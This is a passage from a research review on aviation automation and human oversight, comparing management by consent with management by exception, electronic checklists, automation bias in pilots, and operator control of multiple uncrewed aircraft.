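A second pilot may not help much. Olson cites research by Kathy Mosier and Linda Skitka in which a second crew member caught relatively few errors. Olson attributes this to both pilots having a similar picture of the situation and the automation. If neither expects the deletion, they have no reason to open the page.

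Pilots can also fail to recall what they have learned when it applies. Olson describes such knowledge as inert. For example, pilots may learn to program a holding pattern in training but be unable to do it when a controller asks for one months later. A pilot might likewise be able to answer an exam question about runway changes but not think of the deletion during a descent.

The delay between an entry and its effect also makes errors harder to catch. In the runway example, the deletion may have no visible effect for several minutes, until the aircraft descends past the altitude in the deleted restriction. On long flights, the delay can be hours, so a relief crew may be watching the automation carry out entries that someone else made and approved.

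Olson's suggested remedies focus on feedback. Displays should show what the automation is doing and why, and use colour, brightness or sound to draw attention to changes. Designers should also replace rows of numbers with graphics where pilots have to combine several values, such as when judging a descent path. A side view of the descent, for example, might show the 10,000-foot restriction disappearing.

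A more ambitious remedy is to have a computer look for the conflicts. W. Cha and Ken Funk worked on an "agenda manager" that inferred pilots' goals from their statements and actions, compared those goals with the automation's, and identified mismatches. In Olson's judgment, it was only partly successful by 2001.

### How well pilots can explain a surprise

If pilots miss conflicts because they cannot predict the automation, they should also have trouble explaining its behaviour afterwards. In *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave 202 airline pilots written descriptions of events in which properly working automation had surprised a crew. The pilots listed as many possible causes as they could. The researchers analysed 178 of the questionnaires and accepted any explanation that named an accurate cause, even if it did not describe how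 that cause produced the behaviour.

| Event | Pilots with only acceptable explanations | Pilots with none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The aircraft overshot the approach beam after a sharp turn | 83% | 9% |
| It kept climbing after the pilot set a new, lower altitude | 49% | 42% |
| It flew straight ahead after takeoff when the pilot had selected a turn | 48% | 32% |
| It kept its heading after a runway change and did not join the new approach | 29% | 58% |
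| It missed the altitude restrictions in a correctly programmed descent | 21% | 61% |

Pilots did best on the overshoot, which happens when the aircraft meets the beam too fast and at too sharp an angle to turn in time. It can happen for the same reasons when a pilot flies by hand.

Pilots did worst on the two events that depend on how the flight management computer stores data and calculates a path. In the runway event, the new approach may leave a gap in the planned route, and the computer may then hold the last heading instead of closing the gap. The gap does not appear if the crew makes the change before a point that both approaches share. So the same entry can work on one flight and fail on another, and the crew cannot easily see why.

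Mauro and colleagues conclude that understanding declined as the automation became more complex. This conclusion is reasonable but not firm, because it is based on five events that differed in many ways.

The pilots in this study had some advantages over those in the simulator, since they knew that something had gone wrong and did not have to fly while they thought about it. But some of the events may not have applied to the aircraft they flew at the time. In the runway event, unlike in Olson's example, the computer failed to do something the crew wanted. Even so, if most pilots cannot explain what happened after a runway change, few are likely to have predicted it while deciding whether to approve one.

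Mauro and colleagues want pilots to learn four things about each mode of the automation: what it controls, what data it uses, what its target is, and what it will do when it reaches the target or fails to. Pilots need this knowledge to form an expectation. Mauro and colleagues think crews taught only a fixed set of procedures are unprepared for situations that the procedures do not cover.

### Time pressure, trust and experience

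Time pressure significantly reduced the pilots' ability to detect problems. Olson cites a review by A. Edland and O. Svenson, which found that people making decisions under time pressure use less information or use it more superficially. They also give more weight to the sources they consider important and tend to settle on a single strategy. A pilot with only a few seconds to respond to a runway change would probably read the runway number, glance at the map and accept.

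This makes the pilots' survey answers harder to act on. Time pressure made them more willing to accept management by exception, but it also made them worse at catching errors. Consent may therefore offer little protection when pilots are hurried, but management by exception also relies on them to notice errors. Together, the survey and the experiment suggest that designers should first try to give pilots more time, for example by sending the clearance earlier.

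Trust in air traffic control had a more predictable effect than trust in automation. In the dissertation, Olson found that pilots with high trust in controllers detected fewer conflicts. This fits the MIT researchers' suggestion that pilots accept odd routes because they assume the controller has a reason.

Low trust in automation was also associated with poor detection, which is surprising because a suspicious pilot might be expected to check more. Distrust may have been partly a symptom of not understanding the system. A pilot who finds the automation unpredictable may be wary of it without knowing what to check.

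The questionnaire results offer some support for this. Pilots who considered the flight management system more predictable explained the surprises better. Those who considered it more complex also explained the missed altitude restrictions better. The pilots who understood the system best may have seen it as complicated but consistent.

Other explanations are possible. Pilots who distrust the automation may use it less and so get less practice at predicting it, or pilots who have often missed its errors may have learned to distrust it. Olson's finding is an association, so it does not show that increasing pilots' trust in automation would help them detect errors.

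Pilots did not get steadily better at detecting inappropriate behaviour by the data link system as they gained experience. Those with 600 to 1,500 hours on their current aircraft type were the least likely to detect it. Olson suggests that they had forgotten part of their initial training and had not yet learned enough on the job to make up for it. If so, a refresher course would be most useful at this stage.

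The pattern is plausible but needs confirmation. The experiment had only thirty pilots, so each band of experience must have contained few, and two or three unusually weak performers could have produced a dip. Mauro and colleagues found no relation between flight experience and the quality of pilots' explanations, but this does not rule out Olson's result. They measured total and recent flying, not hours on the current aircraft type, and the tests they describe are better suited to finding a steady trend than a dip in the middle.

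### A "descent" to a higher altitude

Automatic loading made one of the conflicts harder to notice. The controller cleared the aircraft to descend to an altitude that was above it, as if an aircraft at 11,000 feet were told to descend to 13,000. A pilot can spot this problem without special knowledge of the automation, just by comparing the cleared altitude with the aircraft's present altitude.

When the clearance loaded automatically, pilots were less likely to notice a problem with it. Olson attributes this to poorer knowledge of the aircraft's current state. Setting an altitude by hand may itself provide a reminder, because a pilot entering 13,000 feet has to turn the knob upward, which is odd in a descent. With automatic loading, the new number appears in the window and the pilot only has to approve it.

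Pilots could still stop the error after approving the instruction, when the aircraft began to climb. But those who did not know their altitude well intervened late or did the wrong thing. Some assumed the autopilot was faulty and tried to troubleshoot it. It was correctly following the instruction they had approved, so the useful response was to stop the climb and query the clearance.

Hahn and Hansman had found the opposite at MIT, where pilots caught more routing errors when the clearance loaded automatically. That difference was not statistically reliable, so it may have been due to chance, which could explain why the two results disagree.

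They can also both be right, because the pilots were doing different tasks. To catch the MIT routing errors, they had to think about where the whole route led and whether it suited the runway or the destination. Typing waypoints took time away from this and helped little with it. To catch the impossible descent, they had to know only the aircraft's current altitude, and setting the new altitude by hand would have brought them close to that number.

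The two systems also automated different tasks. The MIT system loaded the new route into the flight management system. Olson's system also loaded clearances into the mode control panel, so pilots no longer had to dial in the targets themselves.

Olson draws a similar distinction between the general route of the flight and the details of what the aircraft is doing now. Automation can free pilots to think about the route while making them less aware of the details. Olson also cites experiments by Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel on how people detect failures during automatic approaches. Automation could improve detection if it reduced the pilot's workload without reducing feedback to the pilot.

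If this account is correct, automatic loading should help pilots catch an approach point on the wrong side of the airport, but make them more likely to miss an altitude that is above the aircraft when it should be below, or the reverse. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same pilots both kinds of error, with and without automatic loading, on the equipment they normally fly. Without such a test, it would be unwise to conclude from either experiment that automatic loading is good or bad for checking in general.

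### The missing comparison with exception

Olson and Sarter showed that management by consent can fail, but they did not test whether management by exception would have done better. That would have required a second condition in which the same clearances took effect unless the pilot stopped them. Researchers have compared the two approaches for uncrewed aircraft and in air traffic control.

The pilots in this experiment usually failed because they did not see what was wrong with a proposal they had examined. Requiring their consent would have protected them if they had overlooked the proposal, but it did not protect them from this error, and missing the same conflict under management by exception would have had the same result.

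It is hard to predict whether they would have missed it. A pilot who knows that the aircraft will act in thirty seconds might look more carefully, or might stop looking after a few hundred correct actions. The pilot might also use the time saved on approvals to watch the instruments. The experiment provides no evidence for or against any of these possibilities, and the survey shows only which arrangement pilots thought they would like.

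Designers could make consent better informed by requiring separate approval for the hidden part of an action. For example, the flight management system could display "Delete altitude restrictions?" before it applied a new runway. The pilot could then refuse the deletion without having to remember that it happens or find it on a crowded page. But this would add another approval during the descent, when pilots have the least time to read one, and a pilot who saw the question on every runway change might soon answer it without thinking.

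## Checklists and system faults: confirming each step or letting the aircraft do it

A route clearance usually needs one approval from the pilots, but a single system fault can require dozens of actions. Designers must decide whether the pilots should perform these actions, approve them or read about them afterwards.

Engineers can work out in advance most of the response to a hydraulic pump failure in cruise: switch off the failed pump, switch on a backup, and plan for any equipment that will work less well at landing. One design displays the steps and leaves the pilots to move the switches. In a second, the computer proposes each step and carries it out once a pilot approves. In a third, the computer reconfigures the system and then reports what it has done. If both pilots are busy, the first two designs leave the hydraulic system as it was, whereas the third starts the backup pump within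 seconds.

McDonnell Douglas chose the third design for some faults on the MD-11. In 1991, when the aircraft was entering service, Billings noted that the MD-11 reconfigured its subsystems automatically after certain hardware failures. Computers called aircraft system controllers carry out the reconfiguration. In some phases of flight, the MD-11's automation also infers what the pilots intend and adjusts aircraft and engine settings to match the recommended procedure.

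The case for letting the aircraft act first is stronger for system faults than for clearances. A pilot may know something about the weather or the route that makes a clearance unacceptable, but the right response to a failed pump seldom depends on anything outside the aircraft. Airliners also used to carry a flight engineer to look after these systems. Automation helped make two-person crews feasible, so a fault that needs manual work now takes one of only two pilots away from other tasks.

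The computer can misidentify the fault. If a bad sensor leads it to switch off a working pump, the pilots find out only afterwards. They may be able to switch the pump back on, but first they have to suspect that the message is wrong, when such messages are nearly always right.

Boeing aircraft also respond to some faults without the pilots' consent. The 737-800, for instance, disconnects some electrical equipment after certain electrical malfunctions. But with Boeing's electronic checklists, the pilots still carry out the steps, and the computer checks their work.

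### Boeing's electronic checklist

In the 1980s, accident research by Boeing and others showed that errors in carrying out checklists had contributed to a substantial number of accidents. *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (Boorman, 2001) describes the system Boeing developed in response for the 777. When a fault message appears, the computer puts the matching checklist in a queue. The pilot moves each switch by hand, and sensors detect the position of many switches. These "sensed" items turn green only when the switch is in the right position. A box on the screen marks the next incomplete item, and the words "checklist complete" do not appear until every item is done.

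Boorman described two accidents that such a checklist might have prevented. In 1996, the captain of a DC-9 approaching Houston skipped the item for setting the hydraulic pumps to high. The flaps and landing gear did not extend normally, and the aircraft landed with its wheels up. In 1987, the crew of an MD-80 at Detroit skipped the whole taxi checklist, which included setting the flaps. The takeoff warning system did not alert them, and the crash killed 156 people. The 777's system would have marked the skipped item in the first case and displayed the skipped checklist in the second.

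To estimate the wider benefit, Boorman and a colleague at Boeing examined 81 accidents. For each one, they estimated the probability that a checklist error had occurred and the probability that an electronic checklist would then have prevented the accident. They multiplied the two and added up the results. By this estimate, the 777's design would have prevented 15.2 of the accidents, and a simpler version without sensors or a link to the fault messages would have prevented 8.3.

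Boorman acknowledged that the two evaluators were not impartial and that nobody had tested their estimates by experiment. The calculation also does not subtract accidents that might happen when a crew trusts an item that has wrongly turned green. Nearly half of the estimated benefit comes from the sensors and the link to fault messages, which are the features that could tempt a crew to stop checking for themselves.

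### Twelve crews and three checklists

Degani and Palmer (1991) had already looked for this kind of harm in *Electronic checklists*, a NASA simulator study that compared a paper checklist with two electronic versions. Twelve crews from one major airline flew a routine trip of several short legs in a simulated twin-engine airliner, with four crews using each checklist.

The two electronic versions differed in what the pilot had to do before an item counted as complete, but neither set the aircraft's systems for the crew.

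With the manual-sensed version, the pilot confirmed each item by touching it on the screen, and the computer then checked the state of the system. If the item was complete, the display moved on to the next one. If not, the item turned amber.

With the automatic-sensed version, the computer checked every item it could sense, about 70 percent of them, as soon as the pilot opened the checklist. Completed items appeared in green, and the pilot dealt only with the items in white. These were either incomplete or impossible to sense, such as notifying the cabin crew.

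Crews with the automatic version completed the checklist that follows engine start significantly faster than the others. But Degani and Palmer presented evidence of a potential downside to a checklist that fully duplicates the crew's own monitoring. Judging from how the display works, one reason may be that a pilot who opens a mostly green list will attend to the white items. If a sensor wrongly reports that a valve is closed, nothing on the list prompts the pilot to look at the valve. Having to touch the item first makes the pilot stop at that line, though it does not guarantee a look at the valve.

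Confirming items by hand also let the other pilot see the work being done. In video recordings of the flights, pilots in nine of the twelve crews were more likely than chance would predict to look at their colleague's display just after the colleague had touched it. The flying pilot spent the most time looking across in the manual-sensed condition, where the other pilot had to touch every item. When a computer marks an item complete, the other pilot has no such movement to notice.

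### Shutting down the wrong engine

The last leg of the trip included an emergency with misleading evidence. Shortly after takeoff from San Francisco, an engine fire warning came on for nine seconds, but engine temperatures did not indicate a fire. Another aircraft reported hitting birds, and both of the crew's engines began to perform poorly. The right engine was in worse condition and produced very little thrust, so shutting down the left engine was a mistake.

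All twelve crews landed safely, but six shut down the left engine. One of the four crews with paper checklists did so, compared with five of the eight with electronic ones. Aviation Today later reported a rate of 75 percent for the automatic version, or three of four crews, which leaves two of four for the manual-sensed version.

In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) analyzed the emergency and concluded that making checklist procedures more automatic discourages crews from gathering information. Crews with more automated checklists discussed fewer pieces of information on average. Crews that kept both engines running discussed more information about the state of the aircraft. Mosier and colleagues drew the same conclusion about crews who performed steps from memory, so the problem may come less from screens than from any procedure that a crew can complete without looking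 at the system.

The groups were far too small to show whether the type of checklist mattered. Even if it made no difference, the crews using paper checklists would account for one or none of the six shutdowns about one time in four by chance.

An experienced pilot observing in the simulator rated crews with the automatic checklist highest overall on communication and decision-making, at 4.3 out of 5, compared with about 3.9 for paper and 3.8 for the manual-sensed version. During the emergency, ratings for the automatic and paper groups were similar, and those for the manual-sensed group were lower. The observer also tended to give higher ratings to crews who talked less, so a quiet, efficient crew may have looked competent even if it had not discussed which engine was damaged.

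### Automation bias

The engine decision may be a case of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of checking the underlying information. Researchers distinguish two kinds of resulting error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automation did not indicate it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong automated instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

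Professional pilots make both kinds of error. Aviation Today described simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system gave a false engine fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indications of a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that leaving the engine running would be safer without other signs.

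These pilots knew the right rule but did not apply it. A fire warning is an especially demanding test, because ignoring a real fire could be disastrous and a twin- or four-engine aircraft can fly with one engine shut down. Some pilots may have judged a needless shutdown to be the safer mistake, although their answers after the flight do not support that explanation.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots in such scenarios sometimes "remembered" seeing confirming signs that had not been present. A pilot may therefore sincerely report having checked an alert without having done so. This weakens any evidence about checking that relies on pilots' own accounts, including much of what airlines learn from incident reports.

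Pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other information, and they made fewer errors. However, when the experimenters tried to make pilots accountable, performance did not change significantly. The pilots who felt accountable may have been more careful to begin with.

Linda Skitka measured the size of the effect in a simpler setting. Her report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes an experiment in which 80 students kept a moving target centred on a screen while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced when to respond. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

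| Result | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed events that the aid did not announce | 41% | 3% |
| Followed wrong instructions from the aid | 65% | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 89 | 84 |

The last row shows why designers keep adding such aids. Students with the aid did better overall because it was right most of the time, but they did much worse on the events where it failed. On average they thought it gave correct instructions 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent, so their errors did not come from believing that it was nearly perfect. They still followed most of its wrong instructions.

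The participants were students rather than pilots, and a wrong button press in this task had no serious consequences. The experiment is most useful as a comparison because both groups faced the same unannounced events. The group without the aid noticed almost all of them, so the events were not hard to see.

### Whether a second crew member helps

An airliner has two pilots partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka tested this by comparing 48 pairs with 48 students who worked alone. In each pair, one person operated the controls and the other helped monitor the display while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other work.

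Pairs made as many errors as individuals. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31 percent. If a second person had checked independently and equally well, a pair would have missed only about 10 percent, since both would have had to overlook the same event. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also report in their journal account that pairs did no better than individuals on either omission or commission errors.

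The multiplication problems may have kept the second student too busy to help, and the students had not been trained to work together as airline crews are. In a parallel NASA study, professional pilots flying in pairs also showed automation bias, so a second pilot does not eliminate the problem. That study had no solo pilots for comparison, so it does not show whether a second pilot reduces it.

A second pilot can still help by sharing the work, which is different from catching an error that the automation has led both pilots to make. Reitsma (2025), in *Elevated Levels of Automation for Aircraft System & Flight Plan Management*, a dissertation at Delft University of Technology, cites research in which checklists took longer and decision-making was worse with one pilot than with two.

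Skitka also tested three kinds of instruction. Neither telling participants that they must verify every automated instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen message significantly reduced their errors. Explaining automation bias and the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six with the usual training to 2.59, but had no effect on omission errors.

The failure of the on-screen reminder matters for management by consent because a request for approval is also a reminder to check. Billings had warned that approval could become perfunctory, and these results suggest that firmer wording cannot prevent this. Omission errors are even harder to prevent with an approval step, because the automation has not detected the problem and so makes no request.

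### Letting the computer move the switches

In the NASA study, electronic checklists monitored the pilots' actions but did not perform them. In *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks*, Delft researchers Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues (2021) later tested a modified copy of the Boeing 787's checklist in which the computer could carry out many of the steps itself.

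The pilot opens a checklist and presses a button to start the automation. The computer then moves one switch every half-second while a bar shows its progress. The pilot can stop the sequence at any time. Some steps still require the crew, as the table shows.

| Type of step | Who carries it out |
| --- | --- |
| Moving an ordinary switch whose position the aircraft can sense | Computer |
| Waiting for a set time, or calculating the landing distance | Computer |
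| A step that the aircraft cannot sense | Pilot |
| A step that both pilots must confirm, such as moving an engine start lever | Pilots |
| Moving a guarded switch, or any irreversible step | Pilots |

The design combines the two modes. The automation needs the pilot's consent to start a checklist, but then carries out each automated step unless the pilot stops it. At two steps a second, a pilot would have little chance of stopping a wrong step.

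The short version of the checklist also leaves out the steps that the computer will perform. Pilots can open the full list, but they can start the automation without reading it. They may therefore approve actions they have not considered, much as a pilot who approves a new runway can also approve the deletion of altitude restrictions. Unlike in the runway case, however, the Delft researchers reserved the irreversible steps for the pilots, so pilots should be able to undo most automated mistakes.

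### The twelve-pilot experiment

Linskens and colleagues analysed results from twelve airline pilots, six using the standard electronic checklist and six using the automated one. Each pilot dealt with two faults on a simulated flight from Kazakhstan to Russia. In one, a generator's drive shaft failed and part of the electrical system lost power, which brought up twelve checklists. In the other, a hydraulic leak required one main checklist. The pilots did not have to fly the aircraft, but they had to answer radio calls and decide where to land.

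| Median result | Generator fault: standard | Generator fault: automated | Hydraulic leak: standard | Hydraulic leak: automated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time spent on checklists | 729 s | 501 s | 322 s | 187 s |
| Time to choose an airport | 475 s | 233 s | 329 s | 158 s |
| Mental effort, from 0 to 150 | 37.5 | 50.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 |
| Self-rated situation awareness | 18.5 | 15.0 | 21.0 | 16.5 |

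Linskens and colleagues report that automation cut the time spent on checklists by 31 percent for the generator fault and 42 percent for the leak, and halved the time pilots took to choose an airport. These differences were statistically significant. The total time from the fault to the last completed checklist fell by about 30 percent, but that difference was not significant.

Even the statistically significant results are less certain than they look. The published probabilities match one-sided tests, which check only whether the automation made pilots faster. With two-sided tests, none of the time differences would meet the usual 5 percent threshold. Pilots with the automated checklist were also nine years younger on average, at 35, and had about a third fewer flying hours than the other group. Younger pilots may have been quicker with an experimental cockpit made mostly of touchscreens.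 A saving in checklist time is still easy to believe, because the computer did work that pilots would otherwise have done by hand.

The automation did not significantly change the pilots' ratings of their mental effort. Linskens and colleagues suggest that similar effort over a shorter time could mean less work in total. But the pilots gave one rating after each scenario, so the experiment does not show how effort varied within a scenario. Their accuracy in answering radio calls, a measure of spare attention, did not differ significantly either.

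The effect on situation awareness is uncertain too. Scores were lower with the automated checklist for both faults. The differences were not significant, but with six pilots in each group the experiment could easily have missed a real loss. The scores were also self-ratings, and pilots cannot lower their rating for something they do not know they missed. All the pilots who used the automation wanted more feedback about what it had done.

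Linskens and colleagues did not compare accuracy between the two systems, because both mark a checklist as complete only when the steps have been done correctly. They also did not study automation bias or complacency. The results therefore show how quickly pilots finished when the automation worked, but not whether they would have noticed if it had moved the wrong switch.

The pilots' choice of airport gives some evidence about their judgment. After the hydraulic leak, four of the six pilots in each group continued to the planned destination, which the researchers considered the better option. After the generator fault, five pilots using the standard checklist and four using the automated one diverted to the nearer airport. Either choice was defensible, depending on the airline's rules. But the nearer airport had only a satellite-based approach, and none of the twelve pilots considered whether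 they could still fly it after the equipment failure.

The automation did not make the decisions visibly worse, but the pilots did not use the time it saved to ask this question. In the NASA study, crews that discussed less information shut down the wrong engine more often. Deciding in half the time is an improvement if the pilot understands the situation sooner, but not if the pilot considers less of it. Linskens and colleagues suggested that the automation helped pilots understand the situation faster, but they found no significant evidence for or against this.

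### Time saved and checking lost

Skitka's first experiment gives a rough estimate of how often an aid can fail and still be worth having. When the aid was right, students who had it responded correctly to 94 percent of events, compared with 82 percent for students without it. When it was wrong or silent, students with it responded correctly to about 47 percent, compared with 99 percent for those without it. The aid therefore raised correct responses by about 13 percentage points when it worked and lowered them by about 52 when it failed. If all errors are equally serious, the aid is worth having as long as it fails on fewer than about one event in five.

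Aircraft systems are far more reliable than that, which favours automation. But the calculation treats all errors as equally serious. If a mistake made when the automation fails were ten times as serious as an ordinary slip, the limit would drop to about one failure in forty events. The calculation also assumes that people rely on the automation equally however often it fails, but they may check even less when it almost never fails. The numbers come from students pressing buttons, so they illustrate the trade-off but do not set a standard for aircraft.

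This reasoning supports the Delft rule of automating ordinary switches and leaving irreversible steps to the crew. Reitsma estimated that a computer could carry out 39 percent of all checklist items. Automating these items saves time, and a mistake should do relatively little harm. Automating an engine shutdown, however, would save only a few seconds, and a mistake may leave the crew without their better engine.

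Designers may also be able to save time without giving the computer control of the switches. Linskens and colleagues cite a study in which Timothy Etherington and others shortened the checklist and moved some of its information into diagrams of the aircraft's systems. These changes cut completion times by 25 percent for blocked airspeed sensors and 30 percent for a hydraulic failure, although the savings varied widely. If much of the delay comes from reading and searching, better displays could remove it while pilots still handle the system themselves.

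Reitsma then designed displays that show how a fault or bad weather limits where the aircraft can go. In a test with 32 airline pilots, the displays helped them make better-informed decisions and involved them more in replanning the flight, but did not necessarily make them faster. Some pilots avoided airports or areas because of their colour on the map, without fully understanding the reason for the colour. Reitsma recommends training pilots to question such information or check its source, and warns that this extra work could use up the time that automating the checklist had saved.

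## Comparing the two modes with uncrewed aircraft and in air traffic control

The airline pilots in Olson and Sarter's study used only management by consent. Most researchers who compared consent and exception on the same task studied operators who each supervised several uncrewed aircraft from a desk.

*Effects of System Automation Management Strategies and Multi-mission Operator-to-vehicle Ratio* (Liu, Wasson and Vincenzi, 2009) notes that the military wanted more uncrewed aircraft and fewer people to operate them. The choice of mode matters here because one person operating four aircraft may not have time to approve everything they do, so a designer has to decide what an aircraft should do while its operator is busy with another. Airline pilots have a similar problem when the automation needs an answer during a radio call or a checklist.

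### Two, four and one

In 2002, Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and Mark Draper compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception. Twelve participants supervised one, two or four simulated aircraft searching for targets. A decision aid's suggestions were always right for some participants and right 95 percent of the time for the others.

Participants performed better with management by consent than with either of the alternatives. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add that consent produced the highest situation awareness. This fitted the common hypothesis that an intermediate level of automation spares people much of the manual work but keeps them involved enough to cope when the automation fails. The participants' own ratings of workload, awareness and trust were less clear, because the differences between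 modes depended on the number of aircraft and the quality of the aid.

Twelve people are too few to settle the matter, and some of the same researchers soon ran another study. In *Exploring Automation Issues in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Ruff, Calhoun, Draper and colleagues (2004) had sixteen people supervise two or four simulated aircraft. When an aircraft passed a target, its camera took pictures, and the software drew red boxes around objects it classed as hostile. The operator had to correct any wrong boxes and then accept or reject the image. The software also proposed new routes, which the operator was supposed to reject if they crossed a threat or another aircraft's path. Meanwhile, the operator had to watch a status light and look out for unidentified aircraft.

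Under consent, the software waited for the operator's answer, while under exception it went ahead unless the operator vetoed an image within 40 seconds or a route within 15 seconds. One group's software was right on 98 percent of the images and all of the routes. The other group's was right on 75 percent of each.

Operators with four aircraft worked more slowly than those with two, left their aircraft in threat zones for longer and rated the work as harder. Those with the less reliable software processed fewer images, made more errors and trusted the system less. But whether the software waited for approval made little difference, and neither mode was consistently better.

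The veto windows were too long to test management by exception properly. Operators spent an average of 12 seconds on each image in both modes, so the 40-second window rarely ran out. An operator who always answers in time is in effect working under management by consent with a deadline. Ruff and colleagues acknowledged that this made their comparison of the two modes questionable.

### A shorter veto window

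Ruff and colleagues therefore shortened the windows in a second experiment. Sixteen people each supervised four aircraft. Deciding whether to accept a route now took more thought, because the operator had to combine two fuel readings and a resource level.

| | Images | Routes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longer window | 40 s | 15 s |
| Shorter window | 15 s | 10 s |
| Average time operators took | 11.7 s | 7.2 s |

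With the longer window, the software processed about 1 percent of the images without an answer from the operator. With the shorter, 15-second window, which was about a quarter longer than the average response time, it processed 12.4 percent without an answer. Because response times vary, a window has to be much longer than the average to be useful.

The two modes again produced no overall difference in performance. With the shorter window under management by exception, operators found the work harder and more demanding, and they processed images faster than in any other condition. Under management by consent, the time limit did not affect their workload ratings. Ruff and colleagues suggest that operators hurried because the software might do something wrong if they did not answer.

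This result complicates the preference of airline pilots in Olson and Sarter's survey, who found management by exception more attractive under high workload and time pressure. Those pilots may have imagined automation that they could safely leave alone, whereas the operators in this experiment answered most proposals themselves. Management by exception therefore gave the operators the same work with less time to do it.

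The operators mostly chose to check the software's work, even though they had plenty of other things to do. A session with four aircraft contained 66 images and 16 proposed routes. At the average times in the table, these would take nearly fifteen of the sixteen minutes, although images may have spent some of that time waiting in a queue.

Later writers have sometimes overstated these results. Reynolds (2009), in *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*, cites the 2004 paper as evidence that management by exception led to higher workload and poorer performance than management by consent. But Ruff and colleagues found higher workload only with the shorter window, and they found no difference in performance.

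Reynolds then repeated the comparison with the same simulation software, using pilots, air traffic controllers and a human factors group as participants, and found no significant differences in performance, workload or awareness. This result makes the clear advantage for consent in 2002 look less dependable, though it doesn't establish that the two modes are equally good, since a small experiment can easily miss a real difference.

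### Firing unless the operator objects

Cummings and Mitchell tested management by exception on a task where a wrong action would be much more serious. Each of their twelve participants supervised four simulated aircraft that had to destroy targets on a fixed schedule. They divided the participants evenly among four designs.

| Design | What the computer did | Who armed and fired |
| --- | --- | --- |
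| Manual | Showed the schedule as text | Operator |
| Passive | Showed the schedule as a coloured timeline | Operator |
| Active | Also highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes | Operator |
| Super-active | Showed the timeline and, up to 30 seconds before acting, a box for a veto | Computer, unless the operator objected |

The super-active design is management by exception. When a session contained seven unexpected changes, such as a new threat or a system failure, scores did not differ reliably among the four designs. With thirteen changes, the active design had the lowest scores, and the other three did not differ significantly.

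Cummings and Mitchell treated the active design as the closest to management by consent, and concluded that their result was the opposite of the 2002 result. In the active design, the computer suggested changes to the schedule, but operators still armed and fired the weapons by hand. The match with management by consent is therefore loose, because operators were not approving the actions that the super-active design automated.

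In the active design, operators who saw the highlighted busy periods asked to postpone strikes too often. They treated a bottleneck predicted fifteen minutes ahead as just as likely as one predicted in the next five, and neglected what was happening at the time. So the poor scores are evidence that the forecast was distracting, but they are little evidence about whether automation should wait for approval.

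The experiment is more informative about vetoes. Commanders sometimes cancelled a target by text message. In the super-active design, the computer would still fire at it if its preset conditions were met, so the operator had to remember the message and use the veto. In the other designs, a cancelled target was safe unless the operator fired at it.

Operators destroyed eight cancelled targets, seven of them in the busier sessions. Those using the super-active design made more of these errors than those using the passive or active designs, and Cummings and Mitchell saw signs of automation bias. But the differences between designs were not statistically significant, and operators using the manual design also made more errors than the passive and active groups. Operators in the manual group fired every weapon themselves, so overreliance on automatic firing cannot explain their errors. They may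 have lost track of the schedule, which was shown as a table of text.

People with the super-active design did best on questions about the current situation, though this difference was also only marginal. They had fewer tasks and so more time to look around, but they were no better at predicting what would happen next. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, reported similarly mixed results, apparently from the same experiment. Management by exception did best on several measures but led to more catastrophic errors.

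Management by exception may therefore relieve operators of routine work without making them ready to intervene. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, estimated how many aircraft one person could handle. Under management by exception, an aircraft seldom waits for the operator's approval, but it may still wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. In their model, delays in noticing reduced an operator's capacity by 36 percent.

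### Number of aircraft, reliability and time

All these experiments tested the form of management by exception in which the automation announces an action in advance and allows time to veto it. They provide no evidence about automation that acts first and informs the pilot afterwards.

The conflicting results are easier to understand when we consider how often operators miss the deadline to respond. If they always answer in time, the two modes differ only in the pressure of the deadline. When they miss it, management by consent leaves the action undone, while management by exception carries it out unchecked. Adding aircraft or shortening the response window makes missed deadlines more likely. In the first 2004 experiment, people with four aircraft were less likely than those with two to respond before the software acted.

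Studies do not always detect an effect of adding aircraft. *Managing Multiple Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles* (Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre, 2004) mentions a 2003 study on the same simulation software that found no significant difference between two and four aircraft. The amount of work each aircraft requires from the operator probably matters as much as the number of aircraft.

The effect of missed deadlines depends on how reliable the software is. Suppose an operator leaves eight of 66 images unanswered. Under management by consent, all eight would still be waiting. Under management by exception, software that is right 75 percent of the time would process about six correctly and two incorrectly, or three correct actions for each wrong one. At 98 percent reliability, there would be 49 correct actions for each wrong one. That ratio is acceptable if errors only mislabel photographs, but it might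 not be if they involve missiles.

The calculation assumes that operators overlook right and wrong proposals equally often and that the deadline does not affect how well they check. Neither assumption is certain. Hurried operators in the second 2004 experiment worked faster without a detectable loss of accuracy, but there were only sixteen of them.

A reliable aid may also save less time than designers expect. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) reviews later experiments at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. In one, participants planned routes with three levels of automation while supervising one or three aircraft. They took longest when automation was high, because they spent time verifying suggestions that they knew could be wrong. To make this checking quick, designers have to show why the computer chose a route.

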